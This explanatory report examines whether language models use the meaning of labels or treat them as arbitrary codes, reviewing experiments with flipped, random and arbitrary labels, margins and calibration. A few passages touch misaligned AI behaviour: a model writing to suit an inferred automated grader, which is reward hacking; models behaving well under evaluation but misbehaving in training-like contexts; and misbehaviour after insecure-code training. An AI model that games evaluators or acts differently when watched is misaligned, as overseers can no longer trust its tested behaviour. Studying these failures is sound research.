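# Do language models use the meaning of the labels they are trained on, or treat them as arbitrary codes?

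## What it means for a model to use a label's meaning

In machine learning, a label is a word, phrase or code attached to an example, such as "positive" on a film review or "strong conservative" on a political article. Harris, Corra and colleagues (*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, 2026) trained a language model on articles, each with one of four labels, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then asked it to write under the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in that training.

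To follow the new label, the model would have to know that labels in this position describe the political slant of the text that follows. It would also need some idea of what unbiased political writing looks like. The training articles were all slanted, so that idea would have to come from text the model had processed earlier, in which people used the word "unbiased" in the ordinary way. If the model had learned only which string of letters goes with which style, "unbiased" would be a fifth string, no more informative than "purple". The model might then write a blend of the four styles. A blend of left and right can look fairly balanced, so a balanced article does not by itself show that the model used the word's meaning.

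### How language models learn from examples

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a unit of text that is usually a word or piece of a word. The strengths of the connections inside the network are its weights, and training adjusts them when the model makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples of general material. In this material, the word "positive" often appears near praise and "negative" near complaints. A model's semantic prior for a label is what it expects the label word to go with before it sees any examples of the task.

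A pre-trained model can learn a new task in two ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples and changes the model's weights, so the effect persists in all later use. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. The user puts the examples in the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it answers. For example, the prompt might contain some film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then one more review with the label missing. The model continues the pattern by supplying the label, but the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. The two methods also use very different amounts of data. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, put sixteen examples per class in the prompt by default, whereas Harris and colleagues fine-tuned on 6,300 records.

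### Labels as answers and labels as conditions

In the film-review task, the model reads each review and answers with a label, "positive" or "negative", and the experimenter counts how often the label is right.

In the political case, the label appears in the prompt and indicates the kind of response that follows. A label in that position is a condition label. During training it gives a true description of the example, and at deployment the user chooses it to get the behaviour it names. The model never has to produce the label, so experimenters can't simply count correct labels and have to inspect the response itself. A model could be flexible about what it calls a good review but respond rigidly to condition labels, or the reverse, so evidence about one position doesn't apply to the other without further argument.

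### The renaming formula

Suppose that labels are opaque indices, meaning that they serve only to tell cases apart and that any other distinct tokens would do as well. Then exchanging the labels one for one, everywhere, should change the names in the output and nothing else. Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner (2026), in *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning*, prove a property of this kind for a network that they designed to classify new items from a handful of labelled ones. In slightly simplified notation:

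g(σS, x) = σ(g(S, x))

S is the set of labelled examples, x is the new item, and g(S, x) is the label the model gives x after seeing S. σ (sigma) is the renaming, a rule that replaces each old label with one new label, with no two old labels sharing a new one. σS is S with its labels renamed and its items unchanged. On the left side of the equation, the experimenter renames the labels before the model answers. On the right, the model answers first and the experimenter renames its answer. Because the model's output can be partly random, the equals sign means that each label has the same probability on both sides.

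Suppose a model answers "positive" to some review with probability 0.8. If "positive" is replaced with "foo" and "negative" with "bar" throughout the examples, the model should now answer "foo" with probability 0.8, provided the formula holds. Tokens like these, which are unrelated to the task, are called arbitrary labels. The renaming can also swap the two existing words, so that good reviews are labeled "negative" and bad ones "positive". With these flipped labels, as Wei and colleagues point out, a model that used to classify 80% of reviews correctly should score 20% against the original labels, because it follows the new labels as closely as it followed the old ones.

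For condition labels the name sits on the input side, so a consistent renaming should leave the responses exactly as they were. Write c for the condition label, q for the request, r for the response and D for the training set. The prediction is then

P(r | σc, q, σD) = P(r | c, q, D)

where P is the probability of the response, given what stands to the right of the bar.

Engineers can build models that satisfy the formula. *TiCT* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier for time series (measurements that vary over time) in which labels are "abstract, interchangeable symbols". Each artificial training task gives its two classes new random codes, so no code keeps a stable association across tasks. At the output, the network measures how similar the new item is to each labelled example, turns the similarities into weights that add up to one, and scores each class by summing the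 weights of its examples. If two examples marked A have weights 0.5 and 0.2 and one marked B has 0.3, A wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Swapping the names A and B leaves the sums unchanged, so B then wins by 0.7 to 0.3. The network uses the labels only to tell which examples share one, which *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes as the equality pattern among tokens.

Pre-training does roughly the opposite to an ordinary language model, because the word "positive" keeps much the same associations across documents instead of being scrambled between them. So there is little reason to expect the formula to hold exactly at the outset. Experiments can establish how badly it fails, and at what point.

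### Where the use of meaning would show

The rival hypothesis is that the model uses what the label's words mean. It predicts that renaming the labels will change the model's behaviour, which can be tested even before the model has seen any examples. If S is empty, renaming leaves it unchanged, so the formula requires each label to keep the same probability when the names are exchanged. This is possible only if all the labels are equally likely. With two classes, a model that treats labels as opaque indices will therefore be 50% accurate, as long as nothing in the prompt explains the labels. Any reliably higher accuracy must come from associations the model already had.

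A model's accuracy depends on which tokens the experimenter picks as labels. *SALSA* (2025), a paper on classification with language models, compared several pairs of label tokens on RTE, a task where the model judges whether one statement follows from another. With instructions but no worked examples, accuracy varied substantially from pair to pair and was lowest when "N" stood for yes and "Y" for no. If the model treated labels as arbitrary codes, an instruction explaining them would still allow better than chance accuracy, but the choice of tokens should not matter.

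The two hypotheses also predict different learning speeds. If the model treats labels as opaque indices, accuracy should rise equally fast with any set of labels. If it uses their meaning, it should learn ordinary labels faster than arbitrary ones, and flipped labels slowest of all, because the examples must first outweigh a wrong expectation. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit online promotion, reports some results that fit each hypothesis. In one setting, with plenty of examples in the prompt, flipped and abstract labels caught up with the original ones and even slightly passed them. When the task had many fine-grained categories, abstract labels stayed behind at every number of examples tried. Catching up doesn't by itself show that the model treats labels as opaque indices, because a model that started with the words' meanings and gradually gave them up would end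 at the same accuracy, so the early part of the learning curve is more informative.

The two hypotheses differ most sharply on labels that do not appear in the training set. Take two such labels, "unbiased" and "purple", and let σ swap them while leaving all others unchanged. Then σD = D, because neither label occurs in D. Under the arbitrary-code hypothesis, the formula for condition labels therefore implies that the model must respond to "unbiased" exactly as it responds to "purple". The response to "unbiased" can still be sensible, but the model must respond the same way to any other new label, which an experimenter can check.

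*Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026) describes a classifier whose users supply the candidate labels with each request. For one release, the developers presented each label in several wordings during training. That release did better on unfamiliar label sets made of ordinary or borrowed words, but no better on abbreviations or opaque codes, so the improvement was limited to labels whose wording carries information. If the extra training had only taught the classifier to cope with new strings, it should have done better on the codes too.

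### Models that start from one side and move to the other

A model may start from a label's ordinary meaning and then revise it. Wei and colleagues found that large models could follow flipped labels in the prompt, even though these contradicted the words' ordinary meaning, while small models largely kept to that meaning. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that labels are better seen as anchors than as neutral symbols for small models.

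A model can also learn what an arbitrary code refers to. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to state the distances between known cities and places with randomly numbered names, such as "City 50337". They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model could not identify a place just from a nearby city. City 50337 was Paris. No training document said so, but the fine-tuned model could often use what it had already learned about Paris to answer questions about which country City 50337 was in or what people ate there. The ability was unreliable, particularly for smaller models and more complex hidden facts.

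City 50337 is a slightly awkward case for the renaming formula. The experimenters trained ten models with different random numbers and had no reason to expect one number to work better than another. If they were right, the number was an opaque index throughout training, in the formula's sense. After training it was no longer interchangeable with other numbers, because a question about a different number would not have brought up Paris. So "opaque" describes what a label contributes to training, and an opaque label may still have acquired a meaning by the end.

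Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) produced a purer case in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a new token, or neologism, to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and trained only the list of numbers that represents it. The training examples were requests for a "[new token] answer", each followed by an answer of a particular kind, such as a flattering one or a single sentence. Afterwards the model could often describe in English what the token stood for, although it had never seen a description of it.

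### Labels as pointers

A model can also use a label to identify the real situation behind it. Suppose a condition label says that an unbiased reader will judge the article, but an automated grader that favors certain phrases did all the judging during training. The model might use the label to identify that grader and write to suit it. The label would then point the model to what it has learned about the real situation, and the label's description would matter little in itself. Harris and colleagues raise this possibility in an appendix, where they contrast a label that serves as "a key to query its world model" with one that the model takes as a source of truth.

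Renaming the labels cannot distinguish these two cases, because both depend on the words and replacing the words with codes would disrupt both. The experimenter would have to keep the wording fixed and change what the model learns about the judging. Harris and colleagues expect models to take the description at face value to some extent, because the label need only settle some detail of the evaluation that the model was otherwise unsure about. That seems right, but a model could meet that condition and still write mainly for the grader it had inferred. Harris and colleagues say they are uncertain about this failure and that it deserves more attention.

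### The sense of "meaning"

In this report, a model uses a label's meaning to the extent that replacing the label changes the model's behaviour in the direction its existing associations with the word would predict. Experiments can test this without settling whether language models understand anything, which philosophers and cognitive scientists dispute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the sceptical case and the replies to it.

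The clause about direction matters because tokens also differ in ways unrelated to meaning, such as length and rarity. *Seeing the Unseen* even suggests that plain symbols may make a rule easier to learn from many examples. Any of these factors could cause a difference in results between "positive" and "foo", so a failure of the renaming formula shows only that the tokens were not interchangeable. Showing that meaning plays a part requires a pattern like the one in *SALSA*, where the reversed pair did worst.

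The definition refers to the model's own associations, which may differ from a human reader's. Hewitt and colleagues trained a token to make Gemma give one-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for synonyms of the token. One of its suggestions was "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer" in ordinary requests, the average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In the testable sense, "lack" means something like "brief" to Gemma, though no dictionary defines it that way. A developer who relies on the word "unbiased" therefore needs the model to use its associations with the word, and needs those associations to roughly match people's.

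## Choosing the replacement labels and the measure

An experimenter can replace labels in many ways, and the choice determines what the experiment can show. The table gives seven ways to change the labels in the film-review task, where the model receives equal numbers of good and bad reviews, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data.

| Design | Labels on the film reviews | What it isolates | What it cannot show |
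|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | A coin toss between "positive" and "negative" for each review | Whether the pairing of reviews with labels affects the model at all | Whether the words' meaning helps |
| Flipped labels | "Negative" for good reviews, "positive" for bad ones | Which has more influence when examples and words conflict | Whether a failure comes from attachment to the words or from weak learning |
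| Arbitrary labels | "Foo" and "bar" | Learning from the examples without help from the words | Whether the model would give up a meaning it already has |
| Shuffled pairing | The real labels, dealt out again at random before training | The link between label and review, as opposed to extra training on the same text | Whether that link depends on meaning |
| Placebo text | "By someone who went on Monday" for "by someone who enjoyed it" | A description's content, as opposed to its length and style | Which part of the content matters |
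| Paraphrase | "Favourable" and "unfavourable" | Meaning, as opposed to one particular string | Whether the model follows the statement or only its topic |
| New token | Two tokens added to the vocabulary | Associations that come only from the new training | Whether the model uses meanings it learned earlier |

The flipped and arbitrary designs work best together. If a model learns "foo" and "bar" from sixteen examples but can't learn the flipped labels from the same sixteen, the ordinary meaning of the flipped labels is probably interfering. If it learns neither, the examples may be too few or the task too hard.

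Assigning labels at random and shuffling the existing ones both break the link between review and label, but random assignment can also leave a prompt with mostly "positive" labels. Shuffling keeps the count of each label fixed. *ReplayLens* (2026), an audit of how agents use outcomes, shuffles labels within each of 192 training blocks and repeats the shuffle five times. Repetition matters especially in short prompts, because with two good and two bad reviews there are only six ways to assign the labels. One of them restores the original pairing, and another reverses every label.

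*Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (2026), which studies models that complete computer-aided design programs, uses a derangement, a stricter shuffle in which no program keeps its own descriptive header. With only two labels, a shuffle that gave every review the wrong label would produce the flipped design.

A control with shuffled labels can show that an apparent benefit of the labels comes from something else. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of how language models decide when to act, training on the real labels raised accuracy on held-out questions by 17 to 24 points, while training on shuffled labels lowered it. On outside benchmarks, training on shuffled labels produced changes as large as training on the real ones, so the labels did not cause those changes. The control doesn't show whether a model uses a label's meaning, because shuffling would also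 stop an arbitrary code from working.

### Longer labels and new tokens

A placebo is useful when the label is a whole sentence, because adding a sentence also makes the prompt longer and changes its style. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which studies training prompts that ask for an unwanted behaviour, compared a prompt about writing insecure code with a similarly worded placebo that did not mention security flaws. Only the first prompt reduced the wider misbehaviour that usually follows training on insecure code.

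The baseline prompt in the political experiment by Harris and colleagues had no label text, so it differed from the labelled prompts in length and format as well as content. Each label also came with a one-line description. The one for "unbiased" described equal intellectual rigour for all political perspectives. Replacing only the word with a code would leave most of its meaning in the prompt, so a fair test would have to replace the description too.

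Paraphrases need a second check, because a model may respond to a phrase's topic and ignore what the phrase asserts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained models with a new token in the prompt and later replaced it with English synonyms. The synonyms often still brought out the misaligned behaviour, but negating the original prompt often did too, so the synonym result does not by itself show that the models used the token's meaning. With film reviews, an experimenter could test whether the model treats "by someone who did not enjoy it" as the opposite of "by someone who enjoyed it".

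A new token does not appear in the pre-training data, whereas "foo" appears in a great deal of computer code. But the experimenter has to choose initial values for the list of numbers that represents the new token. Copying them from an existing word gives the token some of that word's associations. If the values are random, the model needs training before it can do much with the token, so random values suit fine-tuning better than prompting.

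### Reading accuracy with flipped labels

When the experimenter scores the model against the flipped answers, so that "negative" is correct for a good review, a score near 100% means the model follows the examples, and a score near 0% means it follows the ordinary meaning of the words. The model's score with natural labels is a practical upper limit on its score with flipped ones.

Wei and colleagues score their main flipped-label experiments against the original labels, so a model that follows the flipped labels gets a low score. Subtracting that score from 100 gives the score against the flipped labels only if every answer is one of the two labels, and they note that small models occasionally answer with something else. If a model scores 20% against the original labels and 10% of its answers are neither label, it scores 70% against the flipped labels, rather than the 80% that subtraction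 would give.

A score near 50% could mean that the model is guessing, giving every review the same label, or following the examples on some reviews and the labels' usual meanings on others. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* reports such a score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews. With eight flipped examples, 52.6% of the answers matched the flipped labels. The examples had an effect, since the same model was 92.5% accurate with natural labels, but we can't tell from the score which of these things the model was doing.

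The same study reports a "semantic override rate" of zero and treats it as evidence that small models cannot remap labels. The rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. Because those two labels always differ, the rate would be zero for any model, even one that followed the flipped examples perfectly.

Errors are easier to interpret in tasks with more than two classes. When a task has only two labels and they are swapped, any valid wrong answer must be the original label, whatever caused the error. Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Prompting Language Models for Linguistic Structure*, shuffled the names of the grammatical classes a model had to assign to words, so that a noun might have to be tagged as an adjective. In 61.4% of its mistakes, the model gave the word its true class name. There were 17 part-of-speech tags, so if the mistakes had been spread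 evenly over the wrong answers, only about 6% would have been the true name.

### Splitting the margin

Accuracy measures whether a model gives the correct label the highest probability, but not how high that probability is. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) tested four Falcon models on SST-2 with randomly labelled examples in the prompt. Only one model lost much accuracy, but all four gave the correct label a lower average log-probability than they did after correctly labelled examples.

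A finer measure is the margin:

margin = log P(label the examples support) − log P(other label)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A margin of 1 nat means the first label is about 2.7 times as probable as the second, and a negative margin means the second is more probable.

Let N be the average margin with natural labels and F the average margin with flipped labels, over the same reviews. Write R for the part that follows the examples and P for the part that follows the words' ordinary meaning. With natural labels the two parts favour the same answer. With flipped labels the examples favour the new answer and the words favour the old one, so P changes sign:

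N = R + P

F = R − P

Adding the equations gives N + F = 2R, and subtracting the second from the first gives N − F = 2P. Therefore

R = (N + F)/2

P = (N − F)/2

Suppose N = 5.0 and F = 0.6. Then R = 5.6/2 = 2.8 and P = 4.4/2 = 2.2, so the words contribute nearly as much as the examples. The natural label is about 148 times as probable as its rival, and the flipped label only about 1.8 times. Accuracy would not show this difference if every review had these margins, because the model would score 100% under both sets of labels.

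Now suppose N = 3.0 and F = −1.0, so R = 1.0 and P = 2.0. The words influence the model more than the examples do, so it keeps giving the ordinary answer and scores 0% against the flipped labels. The examples still have some effect, because R is above zero, but the accuracy score does not show it.

The formulas behave sensibly in two extreme cases. If the prompt contains no examples, the model's answer is the same in both conditions and only the scoring changes, so F = −N and R = 0. If the model treats the labels as arbitrary codes, renaming them leaves the margin unchanged, so N = F and P = 0.

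The formulas give an R and a P for any two margins. To read these as the separate contributions of examples and words, the experimenter has to assume additivity, meaning that the examples contribute equally under both sets of labels and the words contribute equally but with opposite sign. This assumption could easily fail. Suppose that with natural labels the examples contribute 2.8 and the words 2.2, but the conflict in the flipped prompt makes the model rely less on the words, which then subtract only 1.2. Then F = 2.8 − 1.2 = 1.6, and the formulas give R = 3.3 and P = 1.7, although the examples contributed 2.8 both times.

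Arbitrary labels offer a partial check because their P should be close to zero, so their margin should roughly equal R. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) uses this split and reports an R of 2.87 nats for a four-billion-parameter model, compared with a margin of about 1.6 nats with arbitrary labels. Examples may therefore have a stronger effect when the labels are familiar words. If so, R measures the examples' influence with those particular words, not a general ability to learn pairings.

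### Label bias and calibration

A model may favour one label regardless of what the review says. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) describes three common causes: the label is the most frequent one in the prompt, it appears near the end of the prompt, or it was common in the pre-training text. Using each label equally often in the prompt removes only the first cause.

Suppose a model's log-odds for "positive" over "negative" are 4 for good reviews and 2 for bad ones. Both numbers are above zero, so the model always answers "positive" and scores 50% on a balanced test, even though it distinguishes the two kinds of review. Subtracting the constant bias of 3 leaves 1 for good reviews and −1 for bad ones, which makes every answer correct. The bias affects the average margin, the log-odds of the correct label over the wrong one, less than it affects accuracy. The margin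 is 4 for good reviews and −2 for bad ones, so with equal numbers of each it averages 1, the same as it would without the bias. If three quarters of the reviews were good, the bias would not cancel and the average would be 2.5.

Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, call the extreme case label collapse and measure it with these log-odds. They tested five models on 20 pairs of label words and compared calibration methods, which estimate the bias and remove it. Contextual calibration estimates the bias by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A". Batch calibration subtracts the average log-odds over the whole test set, as in the example above. Among 45 collapsed cases with eight examples in the prompt, contextual calibration restored balance in 16. Batch calibration restored balance in all 45 and good accuracy in 36. It could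 not restore good accuracy in the other nine because the corrected log-odds carried no information about the input.

It is less clear how often collapse occurs in ordinary use. Guo and Yuan found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, when given eight alternating examples, answered "positive" for 91% of reviews, whereas the closely related model in *Semantic Anchors* reached 92.5% accuracy on reviews from the same collection. The prompts differed, and only the one in *Semantic Anchors* included an instruction to classify sentiment.

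For yes-or-no questions, an experimenter can also reverse the wording so that "yes" is correct in one version and "no" in the other. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* uses reversed wordings to separate a preference for one answer word from the model's readiness to act.

### Labels that are not as neutral as they look

All five of Guo and Yuan's models leaned towards "circle" over "square" before they saw any examples, even though both words seem unrelated to most classification tasks. With four or more examples, the models answered "circle" at least 80% of the time in 170 of 172 conditions. Choosing two equally common words would not reliably prevent this kind of collapse onto one label. The models favoured the more frequent word in only 7 of the 14 collapsed cases where one word was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other. Their preference before any examples predicted the favoured word in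 33 of 45 cases. Measuring that preference directly is therefore safer than relying on word counts.

Some arbitrary labels also have associations with the task. "0" often goes with "negative" and "1" with "positive", so Wei and colleagues tested both assignments. Reversing the digits did not consistently hurt accuracy as much as flipping natural labels did. Kossen and colleagues did the same test with "A" and "B" and found both assignments about equally easy to learn. If one had been much easier, the letters would not have been arbitrary for that task.

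*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) analyses another problem, which arises when labels have different numbers of tokens. A model's probability for a label is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If one label is a single token with probability 0.20 and another has two tokens with probabilities 0.30 and 0.50, the second gets 0.15 and loses. Taking the geometric mean of its token probabilities raises its score to about 0.39, and it wins. But this correction favours labels whose later tokens are easy to predict, such as "Business & Finance", where "Finance" is nearly certain after "Business &". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore also calibrate the length-adjusted scores. For a test of meaning, it is simpler to pick labels that have the same number of tokens in the model being tested.

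Scoring software can make the same kind of mistake. In one of Guo and Yuan's conditions, a model answered "ancient" for all 200 inputs, but the scoring program checked only the first token, "an", and recorded no valid answers.

### Random seeds and changes of prompt

A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as which examples go into the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense used five seeds per experiment. On a five-class sentiment task, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 42.3 on F1, an accuracy-like score out of 100, with a spread of 9.1 points between seeds. On that task, a four-point difference between natural and arbitrary labels in a single run would be very weak evidence that the labels matter. Blevins and colleagues found a gap of 4.8 points between the best and worst sets of examples even in a 20-billion-parameter model.

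The order of the examples also affects a model's answers. With "cat" and "dog" as labels, one of Guo and Yuan's models mostly answered "cat" when the two classes alternated and "dog" when all the examples of one class came first. An experimenter can reduce this noise by using the same reviews in the same order for natural, flipped and arbitrary labels, then repeating the comparison with new sets of reviews in new orders.

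The rest of the prompt should also stay fixed. Guo and Yuan found that adding a space after "Answer:" changed the direction of the bias. Wei and colleagues found that the smallest of three Codex models learned arbitrary labels less well when the prompt used words related to the task, such as "Review" and "Sentiment", instead of "Input" and "Output". The instruction in *Semantic Anchors* asked the model to classify each review's sentiment as POS or NEG even when the labels in the examples were flipped, so the examples had to outweigh the instruction as well as the label words.

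A fine-tuned model can fail to show a behaviour it has learned when the test prompt differs from the training prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that behaved better under a standard evaluation but misbehaved when the prompt resembled their training context. A label experiment that trains with one prompt and tests only with another could therefore miss a real effect.

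## Replacing labels in the prompt

A classifier trained in the ordinary way on wrong labels learns to give wrong answers. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that wrong labels in a prompt do surprisingly little harm. They gave language models sixteen examples of a task, with either the correct labels or labels drawn at random from the task's possible labels, and scored the answers against the correct labels. They tested six models, with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. The models usually scored higher with correctly labelled examples than with no examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered the scores of nearly all the models by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

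Some models kept most of the benefit of the examples even when every label in the prompt was wrong. MetaICL, a model with extra training in learning from prompts, kept 92% of its improvement in classification. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, kept 97% in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification. In a two-class task, making every label wrong is the same as flipping the labels, so a model that followed the examples would have scored far below chance.

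Min and colleagues then tested which parts of the examples helped. When they replaced the inputs with random sentences from another source, three of the four set-ups lost 3 to 16 points. When they replaced the labels with random English words, paired with the inputs at random, models that predicted the label directly lost 5 to 16 points. Inputs without labels were no more useful than a prompt with no examples. The examples seemed to help by showing the model the kind of text it would be given, the possible answers and the format.

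Many readers therefore took the result as evidence that examples only identify the task. On this view, the model has already learned from pre-training that praise goes with "positive", and the examples only show which knowledge to use. Min and colleagues wrote that if learning means picking up how the prompt pairs inputs with labels, their models did not learn new tasks. They added that in-context learning might fail on any task whose pairing the model had not already learned.

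The first half of this argument is strong. A model that treated the labels as arbitrary codes would score at chance, just as it would if the prompt had no examples, so the remaining accuracy must have come largely from the model's prior knowledge of what the labels mean.

The second half of the claim, that the pairing in the prompt contributes almost nothing, is less well supported. Random labels contain about as much evidence for one pairing as for its opposite, so even a model that used every example would fall back on its prior. Its results would look much like those of a model that ignored the pairing.

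### Replies to the random-label result

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) challenged the finding a few months later. The experimenters varied the share of correct labels on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁s

Here s is the percentage of examples with the correct label, and the slope β₁ is the model's sensitivity to wrong labels. The slope was about 0.31 in their own set-up, so each percentage point of corrupted labels lowered accuracy by about a third of a point. Random labels in a two-class task are wrong about half the time, so at that slope they would lower accuracy by about 15 points.

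The slope varied widely across datasets. It was slightly negative on some and reached 0.815 on a hate-speech dataset. GPT-J's accuracy there differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. Part of this difference may come from label frequencies, because the dataset is unbalanced and corrupting its labels also changes how often each appears in the prompt. When the experimenters balanced the examples in five unbalanced datasets, sensitivity fell but still averaged 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, and 0.308 for GPT-J.

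A second measure gives the share of the examples' benefit that depends on correct pairing:

(C − W) / (C − Z)

C is accuracy with correct labels, W is accuracy with random labels, and Z is accuracy with no examples. The ratio (C − W)/(C − Z) is the share of the examples' benefit that depends on pairing inputs with their correct labels. If C, W and Z are 90, 80 and 60, the ratio is 10/30, or a third. If examples only identify the task, the ratio should be near zero.

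Some of the disagreement comes from how each study obtained the model's answers. The direct method measures how probable each label is after the review, while the channel method measures how probable the review is after each label. Channel scoring made models less sensitive to wrong labels, and Min and colleagues used it for some of their main comparisons. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* also reports that sensitivity was low on tasks where the model did poorly even with correct labels. A model near chance has little accuracy to lose, so including such tasks in an average makes labels look less important than they are.

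The same study tested arbitrary labels on eight datasets, consistently replacing each real label with a letter, number or random word. Models did better with all three kinds than with real labels assigned at random. They must have learned from the prompt which label stood for which class, because letters and numbers have almost no connection to the classes. Letters and numbers also worked better than random words, perhaps because an unrelated word has associations of its own.

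Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, reconcile the two positions by distinguishing task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the examples and applies what it learned in pre-training, which works even without correct labels. In task learning, it picks up a new pairing of inputs and labels. In experiments with three families of models, recognition alone gave reasonable accuracy but did not improve with larger models or more examples, whereas learning improved with both. If this distinction is right, tests with random labels measure recognition, and a good score on them is little evidence of whether the model can also learn a new pairing.

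A later experiment supports that reading. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) covers several kinds of language model, including some that do not rely on attention, the mechanism most language models use to pass information between tokens. Two small models, Zamba2-1.2B and Mamba2-1.3B, did only slightly better with correct labels than with random ones. The experimenters then flipped the labels, for example by swapping "hate" and "non-hate", and scored the answers against the new labels. On tasks that required understanding a text, both models learned the flipped pairing as the number of examples grew. So a model that does almost as well with random labels as with correct ones can still learn from labels that are consistently flipped.

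### Why a misleading word is worse than an empty one

Blevins and colleagues compared shuffled and arbitrary labels in tasks with many classes. They gave GPT-NeoX ten sentences in which every word had a tag, then asked it to tag the words of a new sentence one by one. In part-of-speech tagging, the tags are codes such as NOUN and ADJ. In entity tagging, they mark the names of people, places and organisations. The researchers tried four sets of labels, and each class kept the same label throughout a prompt.

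| Labels | What a noun is called | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tags | NOUN | 83.6 | 58.1 |
| English class names | noun | 78.1 | 56.9 |
| Arbitrary numbers | a number from 11 to 27 | 62.0 | 40.4 |
| Shuffled tags | the tag of another class, such as ADJ | 41.4 | 19.8 |

Shuffling the tags cut scores by 50.5% in part-of-speech tagging and 65.9% in entity tagging, relative to the original tags. Replacing the tags with arbitrary numbers cut scores by only 25.8% and 30.5%. The examples contained the same information about which words share a label in both conditions, so the scores should have been about equal if the model had treated labels as arbitrary codes.

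When numbers replace the labels, the examples have to create a new association, but when the tags are shuffled, they also have to outweigh an existing association with a different tag. Suppose the examples favour the new label for nouns by 1.5 nats. If that label is a number with no associations, the model gives the right answer. If it is ADJ, and pre-training favours NOUN over ADJ for such words by 2 nats, the model still prefers NOUN by 0.5 nats, even though the examples had the same effect.

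The errors fit this explanation. When the labels were shuffled, a high share of the model's mistakes consisted of giving a word its true tag, and for nouns that share reached 93.9%. Shuffling also did the most damage where the model already had a strong expectation about the tag. GPT-NeoX tagged about half of adjectives correctly even when the prompt contained none, so it already associated ADJ with adjectives. Shuffling reduced its accuracy on them by 96.2%, to nearly zero. By contrast, the model almost never used AUX, the tag for auxiliary verbs such as "have", unless the prompt contained it, and shuffling made no clear difference to its accuracy on those verbs.

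Across the whole task, the model gave the new tag for 41% of words and the true tag for about 36%, so the examples and the semantic prior had similar influence. Blevins and colleagues conclude that models ignore a mapping in the prompt when they already associate the label with a particular class. This is roughly true of adjectives but too strong for the task as a whole.

The model's expectations about the tags can be traced to the Pile, the text GPT-NeoX was trained on. It contains up to 33,000 lines in which NOUN appears in the format of a standard tagging dataset, as well as documentation that explains the tags in plain English. The experimenters found none of their test sentences there. To check whether the model depended on having seen such data, they also tested the English class names as labels. Accuracy fell by only 5.4 points in part-of-speech tagging, and the drop in entity tagging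 was within the margin of error, so most of the advantage of meaningful labels did not require familiarity with the tagging codes.

### What probabilities reveal

In their tests with random labels, Kossen and colleagues recorded the log-probability of the correct label and the entropy of the prediction, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. For two labels, entropy is 0.69 nats when each has a probability of 50%, and about 0.33 nats when the split is 90 to 10.

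They also tracked learning from the first example to the last that would fit in the prompt, which took no extra computing time. A language model predicts every token in its input from the tokens before it, so its prediction at the tenth label shows what it would answer after nine examples. They read off the prediction at each label and got a whole learning curve from one run.

Random labels lowered the log-probability of the correct label in nearly every case where a model could do the task at all, as they did for the Falcon models. For LLaMa-2-70B, the largest model in the study, this happened on all nine tasks. The average loss was 0.51 nats on film-review sentences, so the correct label was typically about 1.7 times as probable after correctly labelled examples as after randomly labelled ones. On a news-topic task, the loss was 0.80 nats.

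Kossen and colleagues suggest four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect from random labels. The earlier study did not measure probabilities. It also generally used sixteen examples, and random labels do more damage as the prompt gets longer. Only one of its models had more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models reacted more strongly. The models may also have performed close to chance on some tasks from the start.

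In another experiment, two of the researchers asked models to identify the sender of private messages the two had exchanged. The messages had never been public, so no model could have learned during pre-training which style belonged to whom. All but one of the models did better than chance, and LLaMa-2 improved with more examples. This contradicts the strict claim that models do not learn new pairings of text and label from a prompt, although a model may still need a general sense of writing style to learn them.

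Models could follow flipped labels more accurately than chance, but they remained less certain than with the original labels, and the gap stopped shrinking well before the prompt was full. At the maximum prompt length, LLaMa-2-70B's entropy with flipped labels was higher than with the original labels by 0.17 nats on film reviews and 1 nat on news topics. Models learned arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" more slowly than the original labels but faster than flipped ones, as expected if models use the words' meaning.

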